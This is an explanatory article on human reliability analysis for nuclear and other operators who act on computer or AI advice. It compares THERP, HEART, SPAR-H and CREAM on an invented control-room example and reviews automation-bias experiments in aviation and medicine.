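# Human reliability analysis for operators who act on AI advice

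## What human reliability analysis measures and how AI advice changes the calculation

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a set of methods for estimating how often people will fail at tasks that safety depends on. An analyst studies a task, such as restarting a pump during an emergency, works out how the person doing it could go wrong, and estimates the probability of failure. Engineers then combine that probability with the failure probabilities of pumps, valves and power supplies to estimate the chance of an accident. Most HRA work has been for nuclear power, though analysts have since applied the methods to the oil industry, road vehicles and air traffic control.

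The field began with Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories, who presented his Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in 1962 and set out its basic arithmetic in *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (1963). He and his colleagues first collected error data mainly for the assembly of nuclear weapons. The finished handbook, written for nuclear power plants, came out in 1983. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) describes every later method as either a refinement of THERP or an attempt to fix its shortcomings.

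Swain had in mind operators who read instruments and follow procedures. Many operators now also work with a machine that suggests a diagnosis or an action. Their chance of error then depends on whether the machine is right, and a single probability of operator failure doesn't show this dependence.

### The number and the failure it belongs to

A human error probability (HEP) is the number of times people fail a task divided by the number of times they attempt it, under stated conditions. If operators attempted a task 1,000 times and failed ten times, the HEP would be 0.01. The conditions are part of the definition because the same operator reading the same gauge has a different HEP at the end of a night shift. Reliability engineers can plot a machine's failures against its age, but Kelly and Boring (2009) point out in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for nuclear regulators,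 that a person's reliability goes up and down within a single day.

Boring puts the probability of human error between 1 in 100,000 for the most reliable actions and 1 for certain failure, with ordinary skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Difficult judgements go wrong far more often. For example, specialists reading breast X-rays may miss well over 10% of cancers (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003, *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*).

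Analysts have often had to rely on expert judgement to estimate error rates for the tasks that matter most. Serious accidents at nuclear plants have been rare, so there are too few attempts at these tasks to calculate the rates by counting errors.

An HEP must also refer to a clearly defined failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term human failure event for an entry in a risk model that represents the loss of a component, system or function through human inaction or a wrong action. Paglioni, Mortenson and Groth (2022), in *The Human Failure Event*, argue that the field has never settled how large a failure this should be. They say several methods leave the choice to the analyst, so the event may be anything from a single failed task to a wrong diagnosis of the whole situation. They would define the event as the failure of an overall objective, and the HEP as the probability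 of that failure.

In an invented example, a plant has lost its normal cooling and the standby pump has not started. The operator has 20 minutes to choose between restarting the pump by hand and lining up water from a reserve tank. Only one of these actions will work, and which one depends on the fault. A computer recommends one of them. If the objective is to restore cooling, the human failure event, under the definition Paglioni and colleagues propose, is that 20 minutes pass without the operator taking the action that works.

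That wording deliberately leaves out the computer. The same event can happen in a control room that has no computer, so an analyst can compare rooms with and without one. If the analyst had written "the operator follows a wrong recommendation", there would be nothing to compare it with, and the count would exclude operators who reject a good recommendation.

### From the control room to the risk model

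A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of equipment and human failures. The analyst starts from a disturbance and traces what could follow, with a branch at each point where a piece of equipment or a person either succeeds or fails. The probabilities for equipment usually come from engineering knowledge, and those for operators come from HRA.

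The output includes minimal cutsets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. In the invented plant, one minimal cutset consists of the loss of normal cooling, the failure of the standby pump to start, and the operator's failure to recover in time. Suppose normal cooling fails once in 100 years, the standby pump then fails to start one time in ten, and an operator without a computer fails one time in 20. The accident frequency from this combination is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years.

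Because the calculation multiplies by the HEP, an error in the HEP changes the result by the same factor. If the operator's true probability of failure is 0.1 rather than 0.05, the accident is twice as likely as calculated. The multiplication also requires the 0.05 to be the operator's probability of failure once cooling is lost and the pump has failed, not under normal conditions.

### How analysts build up an HEP

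Boring lists the features that later methods adopted from THERP, and most analyses apply them in roughly the same order. They are easiest to follow if we start with an operator who has no computer.

The analyst begins with a task analysis, which breaks the job into parts: noticing the alarms, finding out why the pump has not started, deciding which action will work, and carrying it out. Analysts have no agreed standard for how detailed the breakdown should be, and Boring warns that this confuses comparisons between methods.

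The analyst then assigns each part a nominal HEP, a starting value for that type of task, and adjusts it for performance-shaping factors. These are conditions that raise or lower the HEP, such as time pressure, training or display layout. Some methods consider a single factor, usually the time available, and others consider as many as 50. If the nominal HEP for the invented task were 0.01, and the short time and unfamiliar fault together justified multiplying it by five, the adjusted HEP would be 0.05.

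Dependence is a change in the probability of one failure when another has occurred. Suppose the plant added a supervisor to check the operator's choice, and she overlooks one wrong choice in ten when she works from her own reading of the plant. If the two failures were independent, their joint probability would be 0.05 times 0.1, or 0.005. But she is looking at the same displays and has just heard the operator explain the decision. If she overlooks half of this operator's wrong choices, the joint probability is 0.025, five times higher.

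Last, the analyst allows for recovery, the chance that someone notices the error and corrects it before it does harm. The NRC counts a human error as a failure event only if it goes unrecovered. In the invented plant, recovery must happen within the 20 minutes, so an operator who picks the wrong action, sees the water level still falling and switches to the right one in the twelfth minute has not failed. The 0.05 already includes the chance of such a correction by the operator, and there is no supervisor to catch the error.

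None of these steps has an obvious place for the computer. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) observes that the methods use fixed categories of task and context, and that anything outside them is hard to include. It suggests that an analyst could enter the computer under interface quality, task complexity or operator training, though nobody set the values for those factors with such a system in mind.

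Treating AI advice as one more performance-shaping factor raises a further difficulty. Such a factor multiplies the HEP by the same amount every time the task comes up. Advice that helps when it is right and misleads when it is wrong does not have a constant effect, so the analyst needs to treat the two cases separately.

### Advisers, and the errors that go with them

Here, an adviser is any system, from fixed rules to a language model, that gives the operator an alert, diagnosis or recommendation but leaves the decision to the operator.

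Automation bias is the tendency to let an adviser's output replace one's own search for evidence. An operator shows this bias by reading "line up the reserve tank" and going to the valves without checking the state of the pump, even if the recommendation is right. If the recommendation is wrong, acting on it is a commission error. Failing to act because the adviser gave no alert is an omission error.

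The HRA literature uses "omission" and "commission" in an older sense than automation-bias research does, which *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) credits to Swain. In Swain's sense, an omission is a failure to perform a required action, and a commission is a wrong or unnecessary action. Neither definition involves an adviser. The two senses can therefore classify the same error in opposite ways. If an adviser wrongly recommends waiting and the operator waits, the operator has made a commission error in the automation-bias sense and an omission error in Swain's.

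Neither pair of terms was designed to describe operators who reject correct advice. Operators may do this because the adviser has been wrong before, or because its recommendation conflicts with their own reading of the plant. With only two actions to choose from, an operator who rejects the right one either takes the wrong one or runs out of time, and the plant loses its cooling, as it would if the operator had followed bad advice. An analysis limited to automation bias would leave out these cases.

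### The event tree for an advised decision

The tree branches twice. First, the adviser's recommendation is either right or wrong. Then the operator, who has seen it, either takes the action that works or does not. Three probabilities describe the tree: q, that the advice is wrong; a, that the operator errs given wrong advice; and b, that the operator errs given right advice. For the advice to help, the overall probability of error in the tree must be lower than u, the probability that the operator errs without any advice.

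For the invented control room, let q = 0.05, a = 0.30, b = 0.02 and u = 0.05. These numbers are made up and are not evidence about any real adviser.

| Advice | Operator | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Takes the action that works | (1 − q)(1 − b) | 0.931 |
| Right | Errs, for example by rejecting the advice | (1 − q)b | 0.019 |
| Wrong | Sees through it and takes the other action | q(1 − a) | 0.035 |
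| Wrong | Errs, usually by following it | qa | 0.015 |

The human failure event occurs on two of the four paths. Adding them gives

P(error) = q·a + (1 − q)·b

which here is 0.015 + 0.019 = 0.034. Without advice the operator fails 5% of the time, and with it 3.4%, so the adviser removes about a third of the failures. In the risk model the accident frequency falls in the same proportion, from 0.00005 to 0.000034 a year. More than half of the remaining failures happen when the advice is right, simply because the advice is right so often.

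An analyst could reach the same result by giving the adviser a performance-shaping factor of 0.68. But that factor would be out of date once the adviser's error rate changed, and the analyst couldn't work out the new value from the old one.

Strigini and colleagues arrived at this formula in a study of breast screening, where a computer marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. Because the reader makes the final decision, a reader's failure is a failure of the whole system. Their earlier, more optimistic model treated the reader and the computer as redundant components that search for suspicious features in parallel, so a feature is missed only if both miss it. Applied to the control room, that model gives an error probability of q × u = 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, less than a tenth of the 0.034 above.

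They gave the model up because they could not defend its assumptions. A reader who has seen the computer's marks may search or judge differently from one who has not. Some X-rays are probably hard for both the reader and the computer. Readers also may not work in two separate stages, first finding features and then judging them, so it may be impossible to measure the stages separately. The formula with a and b does not depend on these assumptions, because it holds however the advice influences the operator. But an analyst has to estimate a and b with the adviser in use, and cannot take the operator's figures from a control room without one.

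Wrong advice also differs from no advice, so an operator's chance of error after a bad recommendation (a) may not equal the chance without advice (u). Strigini and colleagues saw no evidence that the two were equal in their own case. In the invented control room, a is six times u, and setting a equal to u would lower the calculated chance of error from 0.034 to 0.0215.

### The break-even point

How often can the adviser be wrong before the plant would do better without it? Rearranging the formula makes the answer easy to see:

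P(error) = b + q(a − b)

With a and b fixed, this is a straight line. It starts at b, for an adviser that is never wrong, and rises by a − b as q goes from 0 to 1. Advice reduces error as long as the line lies below u. Setting b + q(a − b) equal to u and solving for q gives

q = (u − b)/(a − b)

For the control room, the threshold is 0.03/0.28, or about 10.7%. An adviser that is wrong less often than this lowers the operator's chance of error, and one that is wrong more often raises it.

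The expression makes sense only when b is below u and u is below a, that is, when right advice helps and wrong advice hurts. If b is at least as high as u, right advice does not help, and an adviser that ever misleads operators does more harm than good. If even wrong advice leaves operators no worse off, there is no break-even point and the adviser is safe at any error rate. This second case is conceivable because a wrong recommendation might still prompt the operator to look at a part of the plant that would otherwise have gone unchecked.

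Solving the same equation for a, with q held at 0.05, shows that advice stops helping once a passes 0.62. The operator in the example could therefore follow bad advice twice as often as assumed, and the adviser would still help slightly.

### Why the adviser's accuracy does not settle the matter

Developers tend to report how often an adviser is right, which is 1 − q. The formula also requires two numbers that describe people. The table varies all three numbers for the invented control room, where the baseline for comparison is still 0.05.

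| Case | q | a | b | P(error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.034 |
| Adviser wrong a tenth as often | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.021 |
| Better adviser, more trusting operator | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.038 |
| Worse adviser, more sceptical operator | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.033 |
| Better adviser, distrusted and distracting | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.061 |

An adviser that is right 98% of the time leaves the plant worse off than no adviser if operators use up their 20 minutes disputing its advice. If operators check the output, even an adviser that is right only 90% of the time does slightly better than the original. Making the adviser ten times more reliable lowers the probability of failure, but never below b, the rate at which operators go wrong even when the advice is good. Strigini and colleagues reach the same conclusion about screening, where only a change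 in the readers can reduce failures below that floor.

Averages can mislead even when a and b are known. Strigini and colleagues gave an example, using illustrative numbers of realistic size, in which 90% of cancers are easy to spot and 10% are difficult. The computer misses 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. Its misses have little effect on easy cases, where readers fail 18% of the time after a computer miss and 14% of the time otherwise. On difficult cases, readers fail 90% of the time after a computer miss and 40% of the time otherwise. Overall, readers with the computer miss 18.9% of cancers.

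Suppose the designers cut the computer's misses by a factor of ten on one kind of case. If they choose the easy cases, the overall failure rate falls only slightly, to 18.7%. If they choose the difficult ones, it falls to 17.1%. But the computer improved on easy cases would itself miss 4.7% of all cancers, against 6.7% for the one improved on difficult cases, so a buyer who compared the computers' own accuracy would pick the one with the higher overall failure rate.

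The headline figure can be even less informative if it covers the wrong cases. Fewer than 1% of women screened have cancer, so a computer that never marked anything would be "right" on more than 99% of X-rays. For a failure event about missed cancers, q must be the share of cancers that the computer misses. Needless recalls of healthy women are a separate failure event and need their own tree, with separate values for q, a and b. The same applies to a control-room adviser that gives alerts.

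The difference a − b does not necessarily measure the harm that bad advice does, as Strigini and colleagues acknowledge. Advisers may go wrong mostly on cases that operators also find hard. A trial could then show many more operator errors after wrong advice than after right advice, even if every operator ignored the advice. The formula would still hold for the cases in the trial, but it would not show that correcting the advice would correct the operator's errors. The break-even point assumes that it would, and so would be unreliable.

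The break-even point also assumes that operators behave the same way when the adviser changes. In the table's third row, the adviser's errors fall by more than half, but the total gets worse because the operator stops checking. Strigini and colleagues therefore trust the straight line only for small changes in the adviser. They thought it might hold reasonably well for breast screening, because cancers are rare and the computer misses few of them, so readers may never see enough misses to notice that the miss rate has changed.

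## Applying THERP, HEART, SPAR-H and CREAM to an advised decision

An analyst who cannot find a, b and u by counting errors usually takes them from an established method, such as THERP, HEART, SPAR-H or CREAM.

Each method estimates an HEP under stated conditions, which can include wrong advice. An analyst can therefore apply a method to the same event three times: without the adviser to get u, with right advice to get b, and with wrong advice to get a. The adviser's error rate, q, must come from another source and stays at 0.05 here.

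In the invented control room, either action takes five minutes to carry out, which leaves 15 of the 20 minutes for deciding. The operator is experienced and has adequate procedures, but is under some stress and has rarely seen this fault. These details and the ratings based on them are made up, but the values attached to the ratings come from the methods' published tables.

### THERP

In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, Boring and Gertman (2016) call THERP a task-matching approach. The analyst breaks the human failure event into subtasks, finds the closest entry for each in the handbook's 27 tables, and adjusts it for stress, type of task and experience. The analyst then puts the subtasks into an event tree and adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in failure to get the human error probability (HEP).

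The control-room task can be split into three subtasks: working out which action is needed, selecting the right control, and completing the steps. For the first, the handbook puts the chance that a crew has not diagnosed an abnormal event at 0.1 after 10 minutes and 0.01 after 20, so an analyst would read off about 0.03 for 15 minutes. Boring and Gertman quote a THERP range of 0.003 to 0.01 per routine operation. Doubling the lower figure for stress gives 0.006 each for selecting the control and completing the steps.

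| Path to failure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Does not find the right action in time | 0.03 | 0.0300 |
| Finds it, but selects the wrong control | 0.97 × 0.006 | 0.0058 |
| Selects the right control, but misses a step | 0.97 × 0.994 × 0.006 | 0.0058 |
| Total (u) | | 0.0416 |

None of the three adjustments obviously covers the adviser, but an analyst can add a fork at the top of the tree, with right advice on one branch and wrong advice on the other. This separates a from b. The tree is hard to fill in, though, because the handbook has no entry for diagnosing a fault while a computer recommends the wrong action.

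One solution is a screening value, a deliberately high number that an analyst uses to find out whether an event deserves closer study. Boring and Gertman give 0.5 as an example. With 0.5 for diagnosis after wrong advice, and the same small chances of slipping in the execution, a is 0.506. If the analyst gives the adviser no credit when it is right, b stays at 0.0416, and the overall probability of error is 0.05 × 0.506 + 0.95 × 0.0416 = 0.065. This is worse than having no adviser, as expected when the analyst assumes that right advice does not help. The result is therefore a reason to study the event more closely, not to remove the adviser.

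An analyst looking for a closer match might instead treat following a recommendation as a routine operation, with an error probability of 0.003. Boring and Gertman warn against this kind of borrowing, using the example of a concert pianist. The first movement of Mozart's concerto K.453 has 3,996 critical keystrokes. At THERP's rates for routine repetitive tasks, the pianist would make between 12 and 40 errors in every performance, too many for a professional soloist. Following a recommendation is also a poor match for a routine operation, because the operator first has to decide whether to believe it.

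The diagnosis table can also mislead analysts, because its values depend on time and an adviser that answers in the first minute appears to save time. If an analyst credits the adviser with saving five minutes, the diagnosis value drops from 0.03 to 0.01, whether the answer is right or wrong.

THERP's dependence equations can represent a second person who checks the first, and an analyst could treat the AI adviser as that second person. But Swain and his colleagues had human checkers in mind, and they drew their data from reactor control rooms, weapons manufacturing and chemical processing, as well as from expert estimates.

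### HEART

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which Jerry Williams introduced in the 1980s, needs much less task analysis. The analyst picks one of a short list of generic tasks, each with a nominal HEP, and then identifies the error-producing conditions that apply. The formula is

HEP = nominal × Π[(m − 1)·p + 1]

Here m is the most that a condition can multiply the HEP by, taken from Williams's table, and p is the proportion of that maximum effect that the analyst judges to be present, from 0 to 1. Π denotes the product of the brackets for all the conditions. Each bracket ranges from 1 when p = 0 to m when p = 1.

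Without the computer, the nearest generic task is F, restoring or shifting a system to a new state by following procedures with some checking (nominal HEP 0.003). The two most relevant conditions are shortage of time for detecting and correcting errors (m = 11) and unfamiliarity with an important but infrequent situation (m = 17). If the analyst sets p at 0.4 for time and 0.1 for unfamiliarity, the factors are (10 × 0.4) + 1 = 5 and (16 × 0.1) + 1 = 2.6, so u = 0.003 × 5 × 2.6 = 0.039. This figure depends mostly on judgement. Raising p for time from 0.4 to 0.6 would increase u to 0.055.

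Of the four methods, only HEART has a task that sounds like an advised decision. Generic task H is responding correctly to a system command even when an automated supervisory system provides an accurate interpretation of the plant's state. Its nominal HEP is 0.00002, by far the lowest on the list. With the same two conditions, the control-room figure becomes 0.00002 × 13 = 0.00026, which is 1/150 of the figure without the computer.

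Because the description of H includes the word "accurate", an analyst who chooses it assumes that q is zero, so 0.00026 can only be used to estimate b. Even that use is doubtful, because H describes an operator who responds to a command. An operator who has to judge a recommendation may reject a good one, and H doesn't seem to cover that.

To estimate a, the analyst has to drop H, because the interpretation is no longer accurate, and return to task F, adding a condition for the bad advice. Unreliable instrumentation fits best by name, but its m is only 1.6, and Williams restricted it to unreliability that operators notice. Advice that is right 19 times out of 20 and then wrong is dangerous because nobody notices that it is unreliable. Poor, ambiguous or ill-matched feedback from the system, with m = 4, is perhaps a closer match. At full effect it gives a = 0.039 × 4 = 0.156.

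Combining the two runs gives 0.05 × 0.156 + 0.95 × 0.00026 = 0.008. On these figures, the adviser removes about four-fifths of the operator's failures. If the analyst had used H for every case, the result would have been 0.00026, about 30 times lower, and the risk model would have left out the adviser's mistakes.

### SPAR-H

The Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human method (SPAR-H) appeared in 2005 as a simplified method for the NRC. It replaces THERP's many tables with two nominal values, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The action value reflects simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial. Under NRC guidance, the analyst first decides whether an event involves diagnosis, action or both. The control-room event involves both.

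The analyst then rates eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics and human-machine interface, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a fixed multiplier. Boring and Blackman explain that the rating levels typically represent nominal, degraded and severely degraded performance, with an enhanced level for some factors.

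In the control room, high stress doubles the diagnosis value and moderate complexity doubles it again. Available time does not lower the value, because the worksheet allows a reduction for extra diagnosis time only when more than 30 minutes are available. The diagnosis part is therefore 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04. The action part, with high stress alone, is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. SPAR-H adds the two, so u = 0.042.

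The interface factor is the natural place for an adviser, since the SPAR-H manual includes the adequacy of computer software in it, as Skogstad and colleagues point out. Its four levels for diagnosis are:

| Interface rating | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 |
| Nominal | 1 |
| Poor | 10 |
| Missing or misleading | 50 |

When the advice is right, the analyst might rate the interface "good", which lowers the diagnosis part to 0.02 and gives b = 0.022. When the advice is wrong, "misleading" seems the obvious rating. The product of the three multipliers is then 2 × 2 × 50 = 200, and multiplying it by 0.01 gives 2, which cannot be a probability.

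SPAR-H has a correction for this. When three or more factors are negative, meaning that each raises the HEP, the analyst uses

HEP = N·C / [N·(C − 1) + 1]

where N is the nominal value and C the product of all the multipliers. However large C becomes, the result stays below 1. For wrong advice it is (0.01 × 200) / (0.01 × 199 + 1) = 2/2.99 = 0.669. Adding the action part gives a = 0.671.

The overall probability of error is then 0.05 × 0.671 + 0.95 × 0.022 = 0.054, higher than the 0.042 without advice. This adviser is wrong 5% of the time, which is above the break-even error rate, (u − b)/(a − b), of about 3%.

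But if a second analyst rates the wrong advice as a "poor" interface, C is 40, the diagnosis part is 0.4/1.39 = 0.288, and a is 0.290. The overall figure becomes 0.035, below 0.042, and the break-even point rises to about 7.5%. The two analysts would then give the plant opposite recommendations, although they disagree only on whether the word "poor" applies to the wrong advice.

Neither "misleading" nor "poor" describes wrong advice well. The manual describes the misleading level as one where instruments are inaccurate or fail to support the diagnosis, so the operator cannot get the information from any source. In the control room the gauges still work, and an operator who looks at them can find out that the advice is wrong, which is a reason to use a multiplier lower than 50. "Poor" suggests a badly laid-out display, but an excellent display can also show a wrong recommendation.

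Both analysts have at least separated a from b. More commonly, an analyst would rate the interface once, for the control room as built. An analyst who thought the adviser was good software would enter 0.5 and report 0.022. That figure is only b, reported as the whole answer, and it would stay the same if the adviser became wrong twice as often.

### CREAM

Erik Hollnagel set out the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) in a 1998 book. He thought context determines human performance more than the type of task does, so his basic method has no list of tasks. The analyst rates nine common performance conditions: the organisation, working conditions, the interface and operational support, procedures, the number of simultaneous goals, available time, time of day, training and experience, and the quality of crew collaboration. Each rating counts as improving reliability, reducing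 it, or making no significant difference.

In CREAM, the analyst counts the conditions that improve reliability and those that reduce it, then uses the two counts to assign the operator to one of four control modes. The modes describe how far ahead the operator can plan, and each has a range of failure probabilities.

| Control mode | How the operator chooses what to do | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Looks ahead to wider goals | 0.000005 to 0.01 |
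| Tactical | Follows a known procedure or rule | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Opportunistic | Reacts to whatever is most noticeable | 0.01 to 0.5 |
| Scrambled | Acts with little or no thought | 0.1 to 1 |

An adviser belongs under the condition for the interface and operational support. If the other eight conditions have no significant effect, the operator is in the tactical mode without the adviser. The analyst rates the support as "supportive" when the advice is right, which adds one condition that improves reliability, and as "inappropriate" when it is wrong, which adds one that reduces reliability. Neither change is enough to move the operator out of the tactical mode. So u, a and b all lie between 0.001 and 0.1, and the analyst cannot distinguish them with the basic method.

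Hollnagel also provided an extended version of CREAM for finer estimates. It has a nominal probability for each kind of cognitive failure, and multiplies it by weights that depend on both the condition and the kind of thinking involved. The nominal probability of a faulty diagnosis is 0.2. An inappropriate interface has a weight of 5 for observation and execution, but 1 for interpretation and planning. These weights make sense for a display that is hard to read or a control that is easy to knock. But wrong advice causes failures of interpretation, so the extended version gives 0.2 for all three runs. An analyst who followed it would conclude that the adviser makes no difference at any error rate.

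### Four answers for one control room

| Method | u | b | a | P(error) with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THERP, with a screening value for a | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.51 | 0.065 |
| HEART, with task H for right advice | 0.039 | 0.0003 | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| SPAR-H, with a misleading interface | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.67 | 0.054 |
| CREAM, basic | 0.001–0.1 | 0.001–0.1 | 0.001–0.1 | 0.001–0.1 |
| CREAM, extended (faulty diagnosis) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

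THERP, HEART and SPAR-H give almost the same value of u, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the ratings were chosen by hand for a plant whose operator was already assumed to fail about one time in 20. The HEPs in SPAR-H also derive from THERP, as Boring and Gertman note, so these two methods cannot independently confirm each other.

The figures with advice differ by a factor of eight and lead to different conclusions about whether to install the computer. In the risk model, where normal cooling and the standby pump fail together once in 1,000 years, the HEART figure gives an accident about once every 125,000 years and the SPAR-H figure gives one about every 18,000. The difference comes almost entirely from a and b, for which the analyst had to borrow values meant for something else.

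A factor of eight isn't unusual in this field. THERP's tables give an error factor for each HEP. The analyst multiplies the median HEP by this factor to get an upper bound and divides by it to get a lower bound. In Boring and Gertman's example, an HEP of 0.001 with an error factor of five runs from 0.0002 to 0.005, a 25-fold range. But those bounds cover only uncertainty about the task the table describes, not the possibility that the analyst looked up the wrong task.

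*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), the draft of the THERP handbook, recommends its probabilities for weighing alternatives within a plant and for rough comparisons between plants. A decision about an adviser is a comparison within a plant, but errors in the probabilities do not cancel out as they would if they affected both options equally. The tables were built for people without advisers, so any error they introduce falls mainly on the option with the adviser.

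### Whether the old methods can still be used

Skogstad and colleagues suggest that, besides the interface, complexity and training factors, an analyst could account for an AI system under teamwork if people come to regard it more as a colleague than as software. Teamwork is a factor in Petro-HRA, a method for the oil industry. Whichever factor the analyst chooses, its multipliers were not set for an AI adviser.

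The SPAR-H worksheet shows how much the result depends on which factor the adviser is placed under. The table below repeats the control-room calculation with the adviser under a different factor in each row. Each row uses the factor's best diagnosis level when the advice is right and its worst level short of certain failure when the advice is wrong.

| Factor used for the adviser | Multipliers (right, wrong) | b | a | P(error) |
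|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.1, 5 | 0.004 | 0.102 | 0.009 |
| Experience and training | 0.5, 10 | 0.022 | 0.290 | 0.035 |
| Interface | 0.5, 50 | 0.022 | 0.671 | 0.054 |

An analyst can defend any of the three rows, and the result differs sixfold between the first and the last. Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and factors designed for AI, if analysts keep using static methods at all.

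Better multipliers would not answer their other objections. A system built on deep learning may have billions of parameters, so nobody can reliably predict its behaviour or list in advance the kinds of error it might lead operators into. If it goes on learning in use, an analysis of how people interact with it soon goes out of date. The operator's role may also change gradually. As the advice improves, people rely on it more, lose practice and become slower to step in, until they are only nominally in the decision loop. Skogstad and colleagues think it would be easy to overestimate operators who rarely act but are still expected to take over. In the formula, a would gradually rise while every rating on the worksheet stayed the same.

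Andreas Bye, of the Halden research project in Norway, is more confident in the existing methods. In *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026), he argues that a nuclear plant has to meet the same safety requirements whatever technology it uses, and that a risk assessment must still establish what can go wrong, how likely it is and what would follow. He thinks the person's role in relation to the technology matters much more for human reliability than how the technology is built. An operator who supervises an automatic system has much the same job whether the system runs on fixed rules or a neural network. Most modern HRA methods start from the human, so analysts can still use them.

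His claim is cautious. He answers "maybe not" when asked whether AI brings failure modes that ordinary automation does not, and he accepts that digital controls and automation may also have brought new failure modes. He shares some of Skogstad and colleagues' worries, and asks whether people who have only monitored a plant for years will still be able to intervene.

Bye notes that operators may trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right, although engineers tend to call a system trusted when it performs well. Misplaced trust raises a, and misplaced distrust raises b. In the four methods' worksheets above, the analyst rates the quality of the advice or of the display but has nowhere to record how far the operator believes it, so a credulous crew and a suspicious crew with the same adviser would get the same HEP.

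Neither paper tests its case against data on operators. Skogstad and colleagues draw on their own experience and on interviews, and Bye offers a general argument about control rooms. The control-room arithmetic shows that Bye is right that the old framework can handle an advised decision, since an analyst can run THERP, HEART or SPAR-H once for right advice and once for wrong, without a new theory of error. But it supports Skogstad and colleagues on the numbers, because the outcome depends on multipliers that the methods' developers chose for instruments, procedures and training, and a plant could choose the box that gave the answer it wanted.

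Bye mentions AI engineers who regard 94% correct answers as good, while nuclear process control works with failure rates nearer one in a million. At roughly 94% accuracy, the choice of multiplier determines whether an adviser helps or harms. An adviser with q = 0.06 would be worth having if SPAR-H's "poor" were the right rating for its mistakes, and harmful if "misleading" were.

### How well the methods predict real crews

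Analysts had reason to be careful with these numbers long before operators began acting on AI advice. Two large studies have compared HRA predictions with the behaviour of licensed crews in simulators.

The International HRA Empirical Study compared analysts' predictions with how crews performed in the Halden simulator. The crews dealt with a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater, each in a simple and a harder version. Before seeing the results, teams of analysts used a range of methods to predict how often the crews would fail and why. Their estimates for the same human failure event often differed by a factor of ten or more. Most teams could broadly tell the hard events from the easy ones, but several gave the hardest events failure probabilities that were much too low. No method was best overall.

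In the harder version of the tube-rupture scenario, a second fault hid the usual signs of the rupture, and the same crews, using the same procedures, did much worse than in the simple version. The misleading information came from the plant, not an adviser, but the result suggests that a can be far above u when advice is wrong, even for trained crews with working instruments elsewhere on the panel.

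Most methods in the international study had only one team, so a poor prediction could have been due to the method or the analysts. The US HRA Empirical Study, run with crews at an American plant, assigned each method to more than one team. Teams using the same method still produced clearly different HEPs. Much of the difference arose before the analysts used any tables, because they understood the scenario differently and had different expectations of what the crew would find difficult. Differences in the levels they chose for factors added to the variation.

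The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, the US power industry's research body, later developed IDHEAS, partly to reduce this variation between analysts. It and other newer methods, such as Phoenix, give more guidance on how a crew might go wrong before the analyst assigns any number. An analyst would need this kind of guidance when assessing an adviser, because the two readings of "misleading" and "poor" depend on what the operator is likely to do with a false recommendation.

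The crews in these studies worked from instruments and procedures, without a computer that recommended an action. The comparisons therefore help analysts judge how far to trust an estimate of u, but there is no such benchmark for a and b. For those, analysts have to use experiments in which people received advice that was sometimes wrong.

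## Estimating how often people follow wrong advice or miss what the system missed

Researchers first measured automation bias in aviation, where they could make a simulated cockpit computer fail on purpose and count how people responded.

### The cockpit experiments

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had a computer that announced these events and recommended a response.

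There were 100 events over eight trials. The computer gave no alert for six events that needed a response, and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students beforehand that the computer could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six means 59% accuracy.) Students followed an average of 3.92 of the computer's six wrong instructions, or 65%. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and about another quarter followed two or fewer.

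Professional pilots make the same errors. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported on pilots who flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco that included a false engine-fire alert. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although they had five other fire indicators to check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate experiment mentioned in the article, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

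### What the clinical figures count

Medicine has produced more controlled studies than aviation, and risk analysts have begun to quote them. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper for nuclear risk specialists, gives two results that look directly usable as values of a. Clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after consulting a computer. Trainee doctors' accuracy in reading electrocardiograms (ECGs) fell from 57% to 48% when they used a system that the experimenters had made inaccurate.

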